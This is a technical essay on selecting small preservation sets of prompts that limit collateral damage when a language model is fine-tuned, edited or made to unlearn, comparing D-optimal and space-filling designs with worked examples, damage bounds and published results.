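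Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, and the standard does not apply to many interventions because there is no set of training examples to leave out. For example, when a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the target is a policy about behaviour. The developer has to decide whether a given chemistry question belongs to the target or to the behaviours worth keeping before anyone can say whether a refusal to answer it is damage.

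## What can D-optimal design guarantee?

A developer who fills a preservation set with the target's neighbours is guessing which behaviours the intervention will damage. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, removes part of the guesswork. Statisticians developed it to choose which measurements to make in an experiment when there are too many to make them all. In preservation, the possible measurements are the changes in loss on behaviours in the candidate pool, and the unknown quantity is the update to the model. The aim is to find a small set of behaviours such that any update that barely changes them also barely changes the rest of the pool.

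### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Suppose each behaviour gradient $g(x)$ has $d$ components, and the gradients in the pool together span all $d$ dimensions. A design gives every behaviour in the pool a weight $w(x)$ of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. The behaviours with positive weight form the preservation set. The design's information matrix is

$$M = \sum_x w(x)\, g(x)\, g(x)^{\top}.$$

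For an update $D$, the product $D^{\top} M D$ is the weighted average of the squared first-order changes in loss, $(g(x)\cdot D)^2$. An update can go undetected in a direction where this product is small. The determinant of $M$ is the product of its eigenvalues, which measure the set's sensitivity in $d$ perpendicular directions, so very low sensitivity in one direction pulls the determinant towards zero. A D-optimal design uses the weights that maximise the determinant.

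In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that these weights also give the best protection to the least protected behaviour. Write

$$v(x) = g(x)^{\top} M^{-1} g(x).$$

This number, a relative of the leverage scores used to build coresets, is large when the gradient of $x$ points in a direction that the selected behaviours hardly cover. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, state the theorem as an equivalence between three conditions:

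- The weights maximise the determinant of $M$.
- The weights minimise the largest $v(x)$ in the pool, which statisticians call G-optimality.
- The largest $v(x)$ in the pool equals $d$.

For any design, the weighted average of $v(x)$ is the trace of $M^{-1}M$, which is $d$, so the largest value is at least $d$. If the developer moves a tiny share of the weight to a behaviour $x$, the logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate $v(x) - d$. When the determinant is at its maximum, no such move can increase it, so $v(x)$ is at most $d$ for every behaviour in the pool, and the largest value is exactly $d$.

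Geometrically, the points where $v$ equals $d$ form the surface of the smallest ellipsoid centred on the origin that contains every gradient in the pool. The gradients of the selected behaviours all lie on that surface.

### From the theorem to a bound on damage

Suppose an update changes the loss on every selected behaviour by at most $e$, to first order. For any other behaviour $b$ in the pool, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

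$$(g(b)\cdot D)^2 = \left(M^{-1/2}g(b)\cdot M^{1/2}D\right)^2 \le v(b)\; D^{\top} M D \le d\,e^2.$$

The factor $D^{\top}MD$ is at most $e^2$ because it is an average of squared changes, none of which exceeds $e^2$. The other factor, $v(b)$, is at most $d$ by the theorem. Taking the square root of their product shows that the first-order damage is at most $e\sqrt{d}$ anywhere in the pool.

The proof uses only the weighted average of the squared changes. A developer who trains with a penalty can therefore apply the design's weights to the squared changes and get the same bound. If the developer instead holds every selected behaviour within $e$, the weights matter only for choosing the set.

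The guarantee holds only if the developer limits both increases and decreases in loss on the selected behaviours. If a selected behaviour has gradient (1, 0) and another behaviour has gradient (−1, 0), an update that lowers the first loss by 1 raises the second by 1.

A similar argument works for KL divergence, with the Fisher matrix $F(x)$ of each prompt in place of $g(x)g(x)^{\top}$. At the optimum, the trace of $M^{-1}F(x)$ is at most $d$ for every prompt. For small updates, the divergence on any prompt in the pool is then at most $d$ times the weighted average on the selected prompts. The factor is $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$ because KL divergence is quadratic in the update.

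### An example with four behaviours

Suppose a model has two parameters and the pool contains four behaviours, with gradients $a$ = (1, 0), $b$ = (0.9, 0.1), $c$ = (0.6, 0.6) and $h$ = (0, 1). The developer can preserve only two of the behaviours.

Suppose the developer chooses $a$ and $b$ and holds each within 0.01. The update (−0.01, 0.19) satisfies both limits, because it changes $a$ by −0.01 and $b$ by 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.01. But it raises the loss on $h$ by 0.19, 19 times the tolerance.

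If the developer chooses $a$ and $h$ instead, neither parameter can move by more than 0.01. The largest possible change is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 for $b$, and 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 for $c$.

| Behaviour | Gradient | Largest change, holding $a$ and $b$ | Largest change, holding $a$ and $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $b$ | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $c$ | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.108 | 0.012 |
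| $h$ | (0, 1) | 0.19 | 0.01 |

With equal weights, the determinant of $M$ is 0.0025 for the pair $a, b$ and 0.25 for the pair $a, h$. For the second pair, $v$ is 2 for $a$ and $h$, 1.64 for $b$ and 1.44 for $c$. The largest value, 2, equals the dimension, so by the theorem no other weighting of the four behaviours does better. For the first pair, $v(h)$ is 362, and $0.01 \times \sqrt{362}$ gives the 0.19 in the table.

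The choice of pair matters only because the tolerance is above zero. If the developer could hold the changes at exactly zero, the pairs $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, h\}$ would protect the whole pool equally well, because both span the plane. In practice the limits are loose, and gradients drift during training.

Better coverage also restricts the intervention. Suppose the target loss has gradient (−1, −1). With $a$ and $b$ held, the update above lowers it by 0.18. With $a$ and $h$ held, no update can lower it by more than 0.02. In a real model, the intervention has to change the model along directions that the pool doesn't use. If the target depends on the same directions as the pool, the bound also limits progress on the target.

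### Approximate designs and inexact gradients

An optimal design can need many behaviours. Lattimore and colleagues report that some optimal design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ behaviours, and that a design whose largest $v(x)$ is $2d$ needs at most $4d \log\log d + 16$. They take the second bound from a 2016 book by Todd, which includes an algorithm that finds such a design in roughly $Nd^2$ steps for a pool of $N$ behaviours.

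| $d$ | Size limit, optimal design | Damage factor, $\sqrt{d}$ | Size limit, approximate design | Damage factor, $\sqrt{2d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 3.2 | 49 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10.0 | 626 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 31.6 | 7,746 | 44.7 |

The approximate design is usually the better choice. At 100 dimensions, it loosens the bound by 41% but cuts the size limit by a factor of eight.

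The first-order estimate is never exact. Let $r$ be the largest gap, anywhere in the pool, between the true change in loss and $g(x)\cdot D$. If the developer measures a change of at most $e$ on every selected behaviour, the first-order change there is at most $e + r$. With an approximate design, the first-order change elsewhere is at most $\sqrt{2d}\,(e+r)$, and the true change can differ from that by another $r$. The full bound is

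$$|\Delta L(x)| \le r + \sqrt{2d}\,(e + r).$$

Lattimore and colleagues prove this inequality for a different problem, in which a learner tries a few actions and estimates the rewards of all the others. Preservation is the special case in which the learner records a reward of zero for every action it tries, with an error of at most $e$ in each record.

The error $r$ can account for most of the bound. With 100 dimensions and $e$ = 0.01, the bound is 0.157 if $r$ is 0.001 and 0.293 if $r$ is 0.01. Even if the selected behaviours show no change, the bound is about 15 times $r$.

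Choosing behaviours better can't always avoid a large factor. Lattimore and colleagues show that high-dimensional spaces contain very many almost perpendicular directions. With 10,000 dimensions, a pool could hold over 250,000 gradients of length 1, with an inner product of at most 0.1 between any two. An update along one of these gradients changes the corresponding behaviour's loss by 1 and every other loss by at most 0.1. Any preservation set that omits even one behaviour therefore allows damage ten times the tolerance.

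Other pools allow a much tighter guarantee, and Lattimore and colleagues define a measure of how tight it can be for a given pool. For a fixed set, each update has a ratio, which is the largest change anywhere in the pool divided by the largest change on the set. The set's worst-case ratio is the highest value over all updates, and the best set of a given size is the one with the lowest worst-case ratio. In the four-behaviour example, the worst-case ratio is 19 for $a$ and $b$ and 1.2 for $a$ and $h$, and no pair has a lower ratio than 1.2. Finding the best set is hard in general, but a developer can compute the worst-case ratio for any one set by solving a series of linear programs. This gives a sharper figure than $\sqrt{d}$ and also works for sets chosen by hand.

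### Selecting the behaviours

Greedy selection adds one behaviour at a time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, use it to choose mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. They start from a small multiple of the identity matrix, $A = \lambda I$, which makes the matrix invertible before the selected examples span the space. At each step, the gain from adding an example with feature vector $\phi$ is

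$$\log\left(1 + \phi^{\top} A^{-1} \phi\right).$$

The method picks the example with the largest gain, adds $\phi\phi^{\top}$ to $A$ and repeats. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse of $A$ in about $d^2$ operations, instead of the roughly $d^3$ needed to recompute it.

An example's gain can only shrink as the set grows, because other examples may already cover its direction. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible increase in the log-determinant for a set of that size. *FisherSFT* (Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) also uses the shrinking gains to save time. Its algorithm stores each example's last computed gain and skips the example if that gain is below the best found in the current step.

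The 63% guarantee applies to the log-determinant and doesn't directly bound the largest $v(x)$. To bound the damage, a developer can compute $v(x)$ for the whole pool after selection and multiply the square root of the largest value by $e$. This bound is valid to first order for any set whose gradients span the space.

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm adjusts weights instead of adding examples one by one. At each step it finds the behaviour with the largest $v(x)$ and moves a fraction

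$$\gamma = \frac{v(x) - d}{d\,(v(x) - 1)}$$

of the total weight to it, which raises the determinant as much as any move towards that behaviour can. The developer can stop once the largest value falls below $2d$. Starting from equal weights on $a$ and $b$, the first step finds $h$, with its value of 362, and gives it just under half of the weight. The largest value then drops to 2.2. The algorithm can leave small weights on unneeded behaviours, such as $b$ here, so the developer may have to prune the set afterwards.

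### The number of dimensions

A language model has billions of parameters, so the raw gradients of 10,000 different prompts will probably be linearly independent. In that case, the gradients span 10,000 dimensions, and the D-optimal design gives every prompt the same weight, so it doesn't help a developer choose a smaller set.

The usual remedy is to compress the gradients. Li and colleagues use a random projection to reduce the gradient of each transformer block to 64 numbers, giving a total of 1,792 to 2,304 depending on the model. This makes the matrix calculations feasible, but compression alone doesn't make the guarantee useful, because even an optimal design has a damage factor of 48 with 2,304 dimensions.

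Compression also adds error. A random projection to $d$ numbers typically changes the inner product of a gradient and an update by about the product of their lengths divided by $\sqrt{d}$. This error becomes part of $r$, which the bound multiplies by $\sqrt{2d}$, giving about 1.4 times the product of the lengths. An inner product can never exceed the product of the lengths, so the bound would be useless to the developer.

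The guarantee is useful only if far fewer than $N$ dimensions matter. This may be the case if the pool's gradients lie close to a small subspace, because a random projection preserves the relationships within it. It may also be the case if the update can move in only a few directions, because the rest of each gradient is then irrelevant. Sun and colleagues, who developed the safety-training method OGPSA, cite evidence that fine-tuning often works in a low-dimensional subspace. To use this for selection, though, a developer would have to know the subspace before training.

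### Units and gradient lengths

D-optimality doesn't depend on the units of the parameters. Rescaling a parameter for every behaviour multiplies every design's determinant by the same number, so the best design stays the same. With the $\lambda I$ term in greedy selection, this holds only approximately.

The relative lengths of the gradients do affect which set is D-optimal. If the developer halves the gradient of $h$ to (0, 0.5), the D-optimal pair changes from $a$ and $h$ to $a$ and $c$. Even averaging the loss over an answer's tokens instead of summing it could change the choice, because the sum gives long answers more influence.

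Li and colleagues faced this issue in their data. After they removed what their other features already explained, the largest remaining gradients came mostly from short problems or from problems the model always solved. These are poor training material, so they gave such gradients less weight. They also rescaled the features to favour topics that the model failed on but could still learn.

For preservation, gradient lengths can express priorities. Doubling a behaviour's gradient treats damage to that behaviour as twice as bad. If the developer then selects the behaviour, the same tolerance allows only half as much change in its original loss. A developer who doesn't rescale the gradients still sets priorities unintentionally, through their original lengths.

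Ranking behaviours by gradient length alone would be a mistake because it ignores redundancy. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) proposes keeping the examples with the largest squared gradients for replay, but leaves testing to future work. If $h$ were (0, 0.9), its squared length would be 0.81, below 0.82 for $b$, so $a$ and $b$ would be chosen under this rule. These two are nearly redundant, and $h$ could then change by 0.171. The determinant would still be larger for $a$ and $h$.

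### Worst case or average case

D-optimal design does not account for how common a behaviour is. Suppose the pool contains 99 behaviours with gradient (1, 0) and one with gradient (0, 1). The D-optimal design gives half of the weight to the one with gradient (0, 1), which a random sample of ten would miss 90% of the time.

I-optimal design instead minimises the average of $v(x)$ over the pool. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a version of it to decide which models to evaluate on a limited budget. In the pool of 100, I-optimal design would give the rare behaviour about 9% of the weight. If the developer then limits the weighted average of the squared changes to $e^2$, the rare behaviour could change by up to 3.3$e$ and the common ones by up to 1.05$e$. Under the D-optimal design, the limit is 1.41$e$ for both.

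The average-case criterion makes sense if the pool reflects how people use the model and small losses on rare uses are acceptable. It also avoids some of the error that comes with higher dimension. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the approximation error no longer grows with $d$ when a learner trains on random examples and only its average squared error counts. But damage to unlisted behaviours often falls on uncommon ones, which can have little effect on the average.

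Strict worst-case control can reduce how much a model learns from later training. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, describe a check that compares the old and new models on stored examples after training, finds the largest KL divergence and scales the update down until that divergence is within a set limit. They tested it on a linear classifier that recognises human activities from phone sensors, learning from five groups of people in turn. With the check, forgetting fell from 1.01 percentage points to zero, but final accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.5%. Freezing the classifier after the first group gave 84.4%, so the check blocked about half of the improvement from later training. Ariq and Shahid didn't choose their examples by optimal design, so a smaller or better set might have reduced accuracy less.

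### Where the bound stops

The bound covers only behaviours in the pool. For a behaviour outside it, the limit is $e\sqrt{v(x)}$, but the developer must think of the behaviour and measure its gradient to compute this. In the four-behaviour example, an outside behaviour with gradient (0, 3) has a $v$ of 18, so its limit is 0.042 when $a$ and $h$ stay within 0.01. If a behaviour depends on a third parameter that no gradient in the pool involves, there is no limit.

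Large updates weaken the bound in two ways. The gap $r$ grows roughly with the square of the update's size. The gradients also change as the model does, so a set that was optimal at the start may cover the new gradients poorly, just as OGPSA's reference directions soon went out of date. Recomputing the design during training would keep each step's $r$ small, but the bounds for each step add up. If each of 100 steps could do 0.01 of damage, the total could reach 1.0.

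Optimal design also tends to select unusual examples, because the gradients it selects lie on the surface of the ellipsoid. A garbled prompt or a wrong reference answer can produce an extreme gradient and so be included in the set. Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022) saw a similar effect in *Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* when they selected images for a replay memory. Choosing the images that were most surprising, given those already stored, filled the memory with outliers. They corrected this by also measuring how well a simple model could explain an example after learning from it, since outliers, unlike useful new examples, stay hard to explain.

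### Evidence from choosing training data

Researchers have tested D-optimality mainly as a way to choose what a model should learn. In FisherSFT, Deb and colleagues use it to select sentences for fine-tuning. They treat the model's last layer as a logistic regression that predicts the next token from a feature vector $\phi$ summarising the text so far. The full information matrix would have more than 100 million rows for a typical model, so they replace it with a much smaller matrix, the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the tokens in the selected sentences. They choose sentences greedily to maximise its log-determinant.

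In a synthetic test with 20 tokens and 10-dimensional features, FisherSFT matched the best rival method's lowest maximum error using 1,000 sentences instead of 2,000. Maximum error is the error on the worst-predicted sentence in the whole dataset, so it's the closest measure in the experiments to the worst damage in a pool.

Deb and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sentences chosen from 10,000 lines of Shakespeare. They gave the fine-tuned models 100 opening phrases, and GPT-4o judged which continuation was more fluent Shakespeare. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred FisherSFT.

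| Sentences selected | Against random choice | Against DensitySampling | Against AskLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 61 | 59 |
| 200 | 56 | 66 | 52 |
| 500 | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 62 | 59 |
| 2,000 | 64 | 54 | 68 |
| 5,000 | 74 | 84 | 74 |

FisherSFT won every comparison, although with 100 phrases, scores in the low or middle fifties could easily be chance. Sentence length may explain part of the advantage. Each token adds to the determinant, so the method tends to favour long sentences. Because the budget was set in sentences rather than tokens, FisherSFT may have trained on more text. A comparison with equal numbers of tokens would settle this.

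Other results are mixed. Averaged over six mathematics tests, Li and colleagues' method beat the strongest alternative by about four points on two Qwen models and by half a point on Llama-3.1-8B. The method combines D-optimality with several other ideas, which may account for part of the gain. *Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied which prompts to use when a small model learns from a larger one's feedback. Its targeted selection methods, including a D-optimal one, did not consistently beat random sampling.

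Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, had more success with other design criteria, based on uncertainty and diversity. On tasks that require written answers, their methods needed half as many annotated prompts to match random selection. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study preference training, where a model learns from comparisons between answers. They prove that a variant of G-optimal design lets this training converge in two rounds if the model's preferences are linear in known features.

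### No direct test on preservation sets

No published experiment seems to have chosen a language model's preservation set by D-optimality and then measured the damage to behaviours outside the set. The damage bound applies established theory to a new use and is not an experimental finding.

The closest precursor comes from image classification. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (Aljundi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) treats each stored example as a constraint that forbids the update from raising that example's loss. The goal is a small set of constraints that allows few updates that the full set would forbid. Since that set is hard to compute, the method chooses examples whose gradients point in different directions, by minimising the sum of the cosines between them. In the four-behaviour pool, this rule also picks $a$ and $h$.

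They tested the idea on handwritten digits that arrived two classes at a time. With room for 300 stored examples, random selection gave 37.5% accuracy over all the digits, and a greedy version of their method gave 82.6%. With room for 500, the figures were 57.9% and 84.8%. But gradients may not have been essential, because with 300 examples, a simpler method that clustered the images by their features scored 75.8%, about the same as a more exact version of their method (75.9%).

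*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) comes nearer to the practical question, though it does not use optimal design. It compares randomly chosen replay examples with examples generated for tasks that might need protection. Both runs used 256 training examples, including 59 for replay. With random replay, the model forgot 5.0% of the answers it had previously got right on held-out tasks, compared with 3.5% with one kind of generated replay. The gain on the new task also fell, from 0.98 to 0.49 percentage points, so the model may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. To rule this out, a trial of D-optimal selection would need to compare sets of equal size at equal success on the target.

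## When is it better to spread the set evenly?

D-optimal design assumes that damage is linear in the features the developer has measured. If it isn't, the design can leave out the prompts that would reveal the damage.

Suppose a developer places a pool of prompts on a scale from −1 (small talk) to 1 (research chemistry), with questions about household chemicals in the middle. If damage follows a straight line, $a + bx$, each prompt $x$ has the features $(1, x)$, and D-optimal design puts half of the weight on each endpoint. A third prompt would repeat an endpoint. This is the right choice for a straight line, because if damage is within $e$ of zero at both ends, it is also within $e$ of zero everywhere between them.

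But suppose safety fine-tuning makes the model refuse questions about cleaning products and changes nothing else. The damage is 0.3 at the midpoint and falls steadily to zero at −0.5 and 0.5. Neither endpoint shows any damage, so the linear model predicts none anywhere.

Three evenly spread prompts, at −2/3, 0 and 2/3, would catch the bump, since every prompt in the pool is within 1/3 of one of them. They do slightly worse if damage is linear, because keeping damage within $e$ at all three still allows up to $1.5e$ at the ends. They can also miss a narrower bump, such as one centred on 1/3 that extends only 1/4 to either side.

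### Minimax and maximin designs

Sets like this are space-filling designs. Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker (1990) defined two kinds, using only the distances between points.

A minimax design minimises the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any point in the pool to the nearest chosen point. For a set $S$, the radius is

$$r = \max_{x}\,\min_{s \in S}\,\text{dist}(x, s).$$

A maximin design instead maximises the smallest distance between any two chosen points. With three points on the line, the minimax design is −2/3, 0 and 2/3, with a radius of 1/3. The maximin design is −1, 0 and 1. Its points are farther apart, but a prompt at 1/2 is 1/2 away from the nearest one. With many features, maximin designs of moderate size often crowd into the corners of the region, a problem that *Exploratory Designs* examines. The minimax criterion suits preservation better because it limits how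 far an unlisted behaviour can be from a listed one.

John, Johnson and colleagues (1995), in *Minimax Distance Designs In 2-Level Factorial-Experiments*, point out that the minimax criterion, unlike D-optimality, assumes no underlying model and doesn't depend on the rank of a matrix. Rank matters when the preservation set is small. If a developer can use only 300 prompts and the features have 2,000 dimensions, the determinant is zero for every possible set, so D-optimality can't rank the sets without a correction such as the $\lambda I$ term. The minimax criterion can still rank them because it uses distances. John and colleagues recommend it when the model is unknown or there are too few runs to estimate all the model's parameters.

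Spreading the set evenly may work almost as well as tailoring it to a model, even when a good model exists. The textbook chapter *Space-filling Design* describes designs tailored to a specific model as strikingly similar to space-filling ones, and in some sense worse.

### Farthest-first selection

Finding the best minimax set in a large pool is usually impractical, but a simple greedy method comes close:

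1. Start the set with any behaviour.
2. Measure the distance from every other behaviour to it.
3. Add the behaviour that is farthest from the set.
4. For each remaining behaviour, compare its distance to the new member with its previous distance to the set, and keep the smaller.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set is full.

The largest distance left at the end is the covering radius, so the developer doesn't need to calculate it separately. Choosing 300 prompts from 10,000 takes about three million distance calculations. On the line, starting at −1, the method adds 1 and then 0. The resulting set has a covering radius of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the best set of three.

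The radius is never more than twice the best possible for a set of the same size. Suppose the method stops with $k$ behaviours and radius $r$, so some behaviour is at distance $r$ from the set. Each member was added at a distance of at least $r$ from the earlier members, because the largest remaining distance never grows. These $k+1$ behaviours are therefore all at least $r$ apart. For any other set of $k$, at least two of them have the same nearest member. By the triangle inequality, one of the two is at least $r/2$ from that member, so no set of $k$ can have a radius below $r/2$.

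The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. One minus the cosine similarity, a common choice, violates it. But it ranks pairs in the same order as the straight-line distance between vectors scaled to length 1, so the method picks the same set with either one, and the guarantee holds for the straight-line distance.

A small radius doesn't ensure good results. Bhatt and colleagues used farthest-first selection on a model's last hidden states to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-2 7B from a pool of 99,000 prompts. MMLU accuracy was 0.6 points lower than with random selection at 20,000 prompts, 1.2 points higher at 30,000 and 0.3 points higher at 45,000. Accuracy on a set of harder reasoning tasks was about 1 point lower each time. A related method, which tries to maximise the total similarity between each prompt in the pool and its nearest chosen prompt, beat random selection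 on MMLU at all three sizes. These experiments measured what the model learned from the chosen data, so they are only indirect evidence about preservation.

Farthest-first selection also shares a weakness with D-optimal design. A garbled prompt is far from everything else, so the method tends to pick it early.

### From distance to a bound on damage

Suppose damage changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every behaviour in the pool lies within $r$ of a selected one. (Here $r$ is the covering radius, not the approximation error of the previous section.) If the damage to each selected behaviour is at most $e$, then for any behaviour $b$ and its nearest selected behaviour $s$,

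$$\text{damage}(b) \le \text{damage}(s) + L\cdot\text{dist}(b, s) \le e + Lr.$$

In the cleaning products example, damage rises from 0 to 0.3 over a distance of 0.5, so $L$ is 0.6. If $e$ is 0.01, three evenly spread prompts limit the damage to 0.21. Six would halve the radius and limit the damage to 0.11.

Unlike the linear bound, $e\sqrt{d}$, this bound applies to large updates and to any measure of damage, including refusal rates. It also requires the developer to limit only increases in damage on the selected behaviours, whereas the linear bound requires limits on decreases too. However, even if the selected behaviours are perfectly preserved, damage to other behaviours could still reach $Lr$.

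The main difficulty is that the developer doesn't know $L$ in advance, because it depends on the intervention. A trial run can show how much damage differs between pairs of nearby prompts, but the steepest difference found is only a lower bound on $L$, and the true value can be very large. In the unlearning experiments by Peleg and colleagues, one model failed on inputs containing "Challenger" but not on those containing "challenger", a nearly discontinuous change between very similar texts.

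For a small update $D$, the damage to two behaviours differs, to first order, by $(g(x) - g(y))\cdot D$. This is at most the distance between their gradients times the length of $D$, so $L$ is the length of $D$. *GONE* (2026) similarly bounds changes in a model's internal representations by a distance times the size of the parameter change.

When the first-order model is accurate, covering the gradients can waste part of the set. A behaviour with gradient (3, 0) is far from one with gradient (1, 0), yet limiting the change in the second also limits the change in the first to three times that amount. Linear design takes this into account, while covering treats the two as unrelated. Spreading the set evenly is therefore most useful when the developer doesn't trust the linear model but expects similar behaviours to suffer similar damage.

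### The cost of dimension

Covering a space takes far more points as its dimension grows. Suppose each point covers everything within 0.1 of it, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Each point then covers a small cube with sides of 0.2. Five of these fit along each side of a cube with sides of length 1, so covering the larger cube takes $5^d$ points in $d$ dimensions.

| Dimensions | Points needed for a radius of 0.1 | Points needed for a radius of 0.25 |
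|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 32 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,024 |

By comparison, a linear model in ten dimensions has an optimal design with at most 55 behaviours. This is enough because, under the linear model, a few measurements determine the damage everywhere else.

Hidden states in a language model have thousands of dimensions, but a real pool doesn't fill them evenly. If the prompts form a few hundred tight clusters, a few hundred choices can cover them well. If the pool instead consists of almost perpendicular vectors of length 1, every pair is about 1.4 apart, and any set that omits a behaviour has a covering radius of about 1.4. Farthest-first selection is then no better than chance. A developer can tell which case applies by plotting the covering radius as the set grows. If the radius hardly falls, spreading the set evenly offers little protection.

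### Which distance predicts shared damage?

The bound is useful only if edits do similar damage to behaviours that are close together. Developers can measure closeness with text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings near each other), with the edited model's own activations, or with behaviour gradients.

Text embeddings take the least compute, but they carry no information about how the edited model processes the text. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) trained six small models on English Wikipedia so that they separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees, then made each one unlearn biology. At the same level of forgetting, under two of three unlearning methods, the model with the greatest separation lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the model with the least. Under the third method,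 its loss was lower by a factor of 1.3. The texts and their embeddings were the same for all six models, so distances between embeddings could not have predicted the difference.

Texts can also share a form without sharing a topic, as the syntactic neighbours in the unlearning experiments did. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that, in an unlearned model, questions of the same form as the forgotten ones had activations and gradients closer to those of the forgotten questions than questions on the same topic did.

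The mathematics of a single layer explains how activations and gradients are related. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights is $\delta k^{\top}$, where $k$ is the key and $\delta$ shows how the loss responds to the layer's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

$$(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)\,(k_1\cdot k_2).$$

If two prompts have similar keys, an edit made for one also changes the layer's output on the other. The $\delta$ factor determines whether that change helps or harms. If the prompts have the same key but opposite values of $\delta$, the edit moves both outputs in the same way but lowers one loss and raises the other. Activations can therefore predict the size of a change well but are poor at predicting whether it helps or harms. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses unlearning in linear and logistic regression and likewise finds that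 damage is concentrated near the forgotten example, where distance is measured between representations instead of inputs.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared activations with gradients directly. They edited facts in three models with five methods and measured how much the predictions on other facts changed, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact for each model. Their measure, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between the two facts' activations at one intermediate layer. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) introduced the alternative, GradSim, which is the cosine similarity between the two facts' gradients. Some affected facts had no connection in meaning to the edited fact. In one illustration, an edit to a political fact changes the model's answer about music.

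Jin and Ren (2024) got very different results in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on many separate tasks and measured the rise in loss on documents from its pretraining data. The table shows Spearman rank correlations between closeness and change, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Intervention | Measure of closeness | Rank correlation |
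|---|---|---|
| Editing one fact (Baser and colleagues) | Activations | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| Editing one fact (Baser and colleagues) | Gradients | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning on a task (Jin and Ren) | Shared words | −0.04 |
| Fine-tuning on a task (Jin and Ren) | Text representations | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning on a task (Jin and Ren) | Gradients | 0.05 |

Part of the gap probably arises because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that spanned a wide range of damage in a trial edit, which tends to raise correlations. They also counted any change in a prediction, whether harmful or not, which favours activations. Jin and Ren's task was also harder, because a whole dataset changes a model in many directions at once and their documents were up to 2,048 tokens long. Safety fine-tuning is more like their experiments than like editing one fact, so a developer shouldn't expect correlations of 0.9.

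Gradients predicted forgetting better in a third study. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions the models had answered wrongly and recorded which correct answers were lost. Among questions whose gradients conflicted with the training, they compared the third with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B forgot 36.0% of the strongest-conflict group and 0.9% of the weakest. The difference was large in most cases, though on medical questions Llama 3.2 3B forgot 12.6% and 11.1%. Conflict was measured with an inner product, which also depends on the length of each gradient. Gradients tend to be longer for less confident answers, which the model would forget more easily anyway.

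All three studies measured closeness to what the model was learning or editing. The covering bound instead requires the assumption that two preserved behaviours close to each other suffer similar damage. This would follow if closeness to the target determined damage, because two behaviours close together are also about equally close to the target. Nobody seems to have tested the assumption directly on preservation sets. A developer could test it in a trial run by checking whether the difference in damage between two prompts grows with the distance between them.

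### Even coverage or extra weight where damage is likely?

Even spreading treats every part of the pool as equally likely to suffer. If the developer has good reason to think some parts are more at risk, an uneven set may be better. *What Should LLMs Forget* samples retained examples more often the closer their representations are to the forget set, because the closest examples had degraded most. However, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that an edit's side effects did not rise steadily with the closeness of two facts' keys, and that dense regions of preserved facts were more likely to suffer. Farthest-first selection gives a dense region no more prompts than a sparse one of the same width.

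It is possible to combine the two aims. Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, first fine-tune a copy of the model with no preservation data and measure how far its predictions drift on each candidate prompt. They give less weight to drift where the original model was already uncertain. They then look for the set $S$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S} u_i + \beta\,\log\det\Big(I + \sum_{i\in S} z_i z_i^{\top}\Big),$$

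where $u_i$ is the drift on prompt $i$, $z_i$ is its average hidden state and $\beta$ sets the importance of variety. The second term is the log-determinant from D-optimal design. With a large $\beta$ the set spreads out, and with a small one it concentrates on the prompts that drifted most.

Concentrating the preservation set too narrowly can harm the behaviours it leaves out. *RECALL* (2026) trained a robot-control model on new data for some tasks while replaying older data. On the tasks without new data, the model succeeded in 90.0% of trials when the replay came from a whole suite of tasks, but in 83.6% when it came only from the tasks being trained. Adding a penalty on changes to important parameters did not reliably make up for the missing data.

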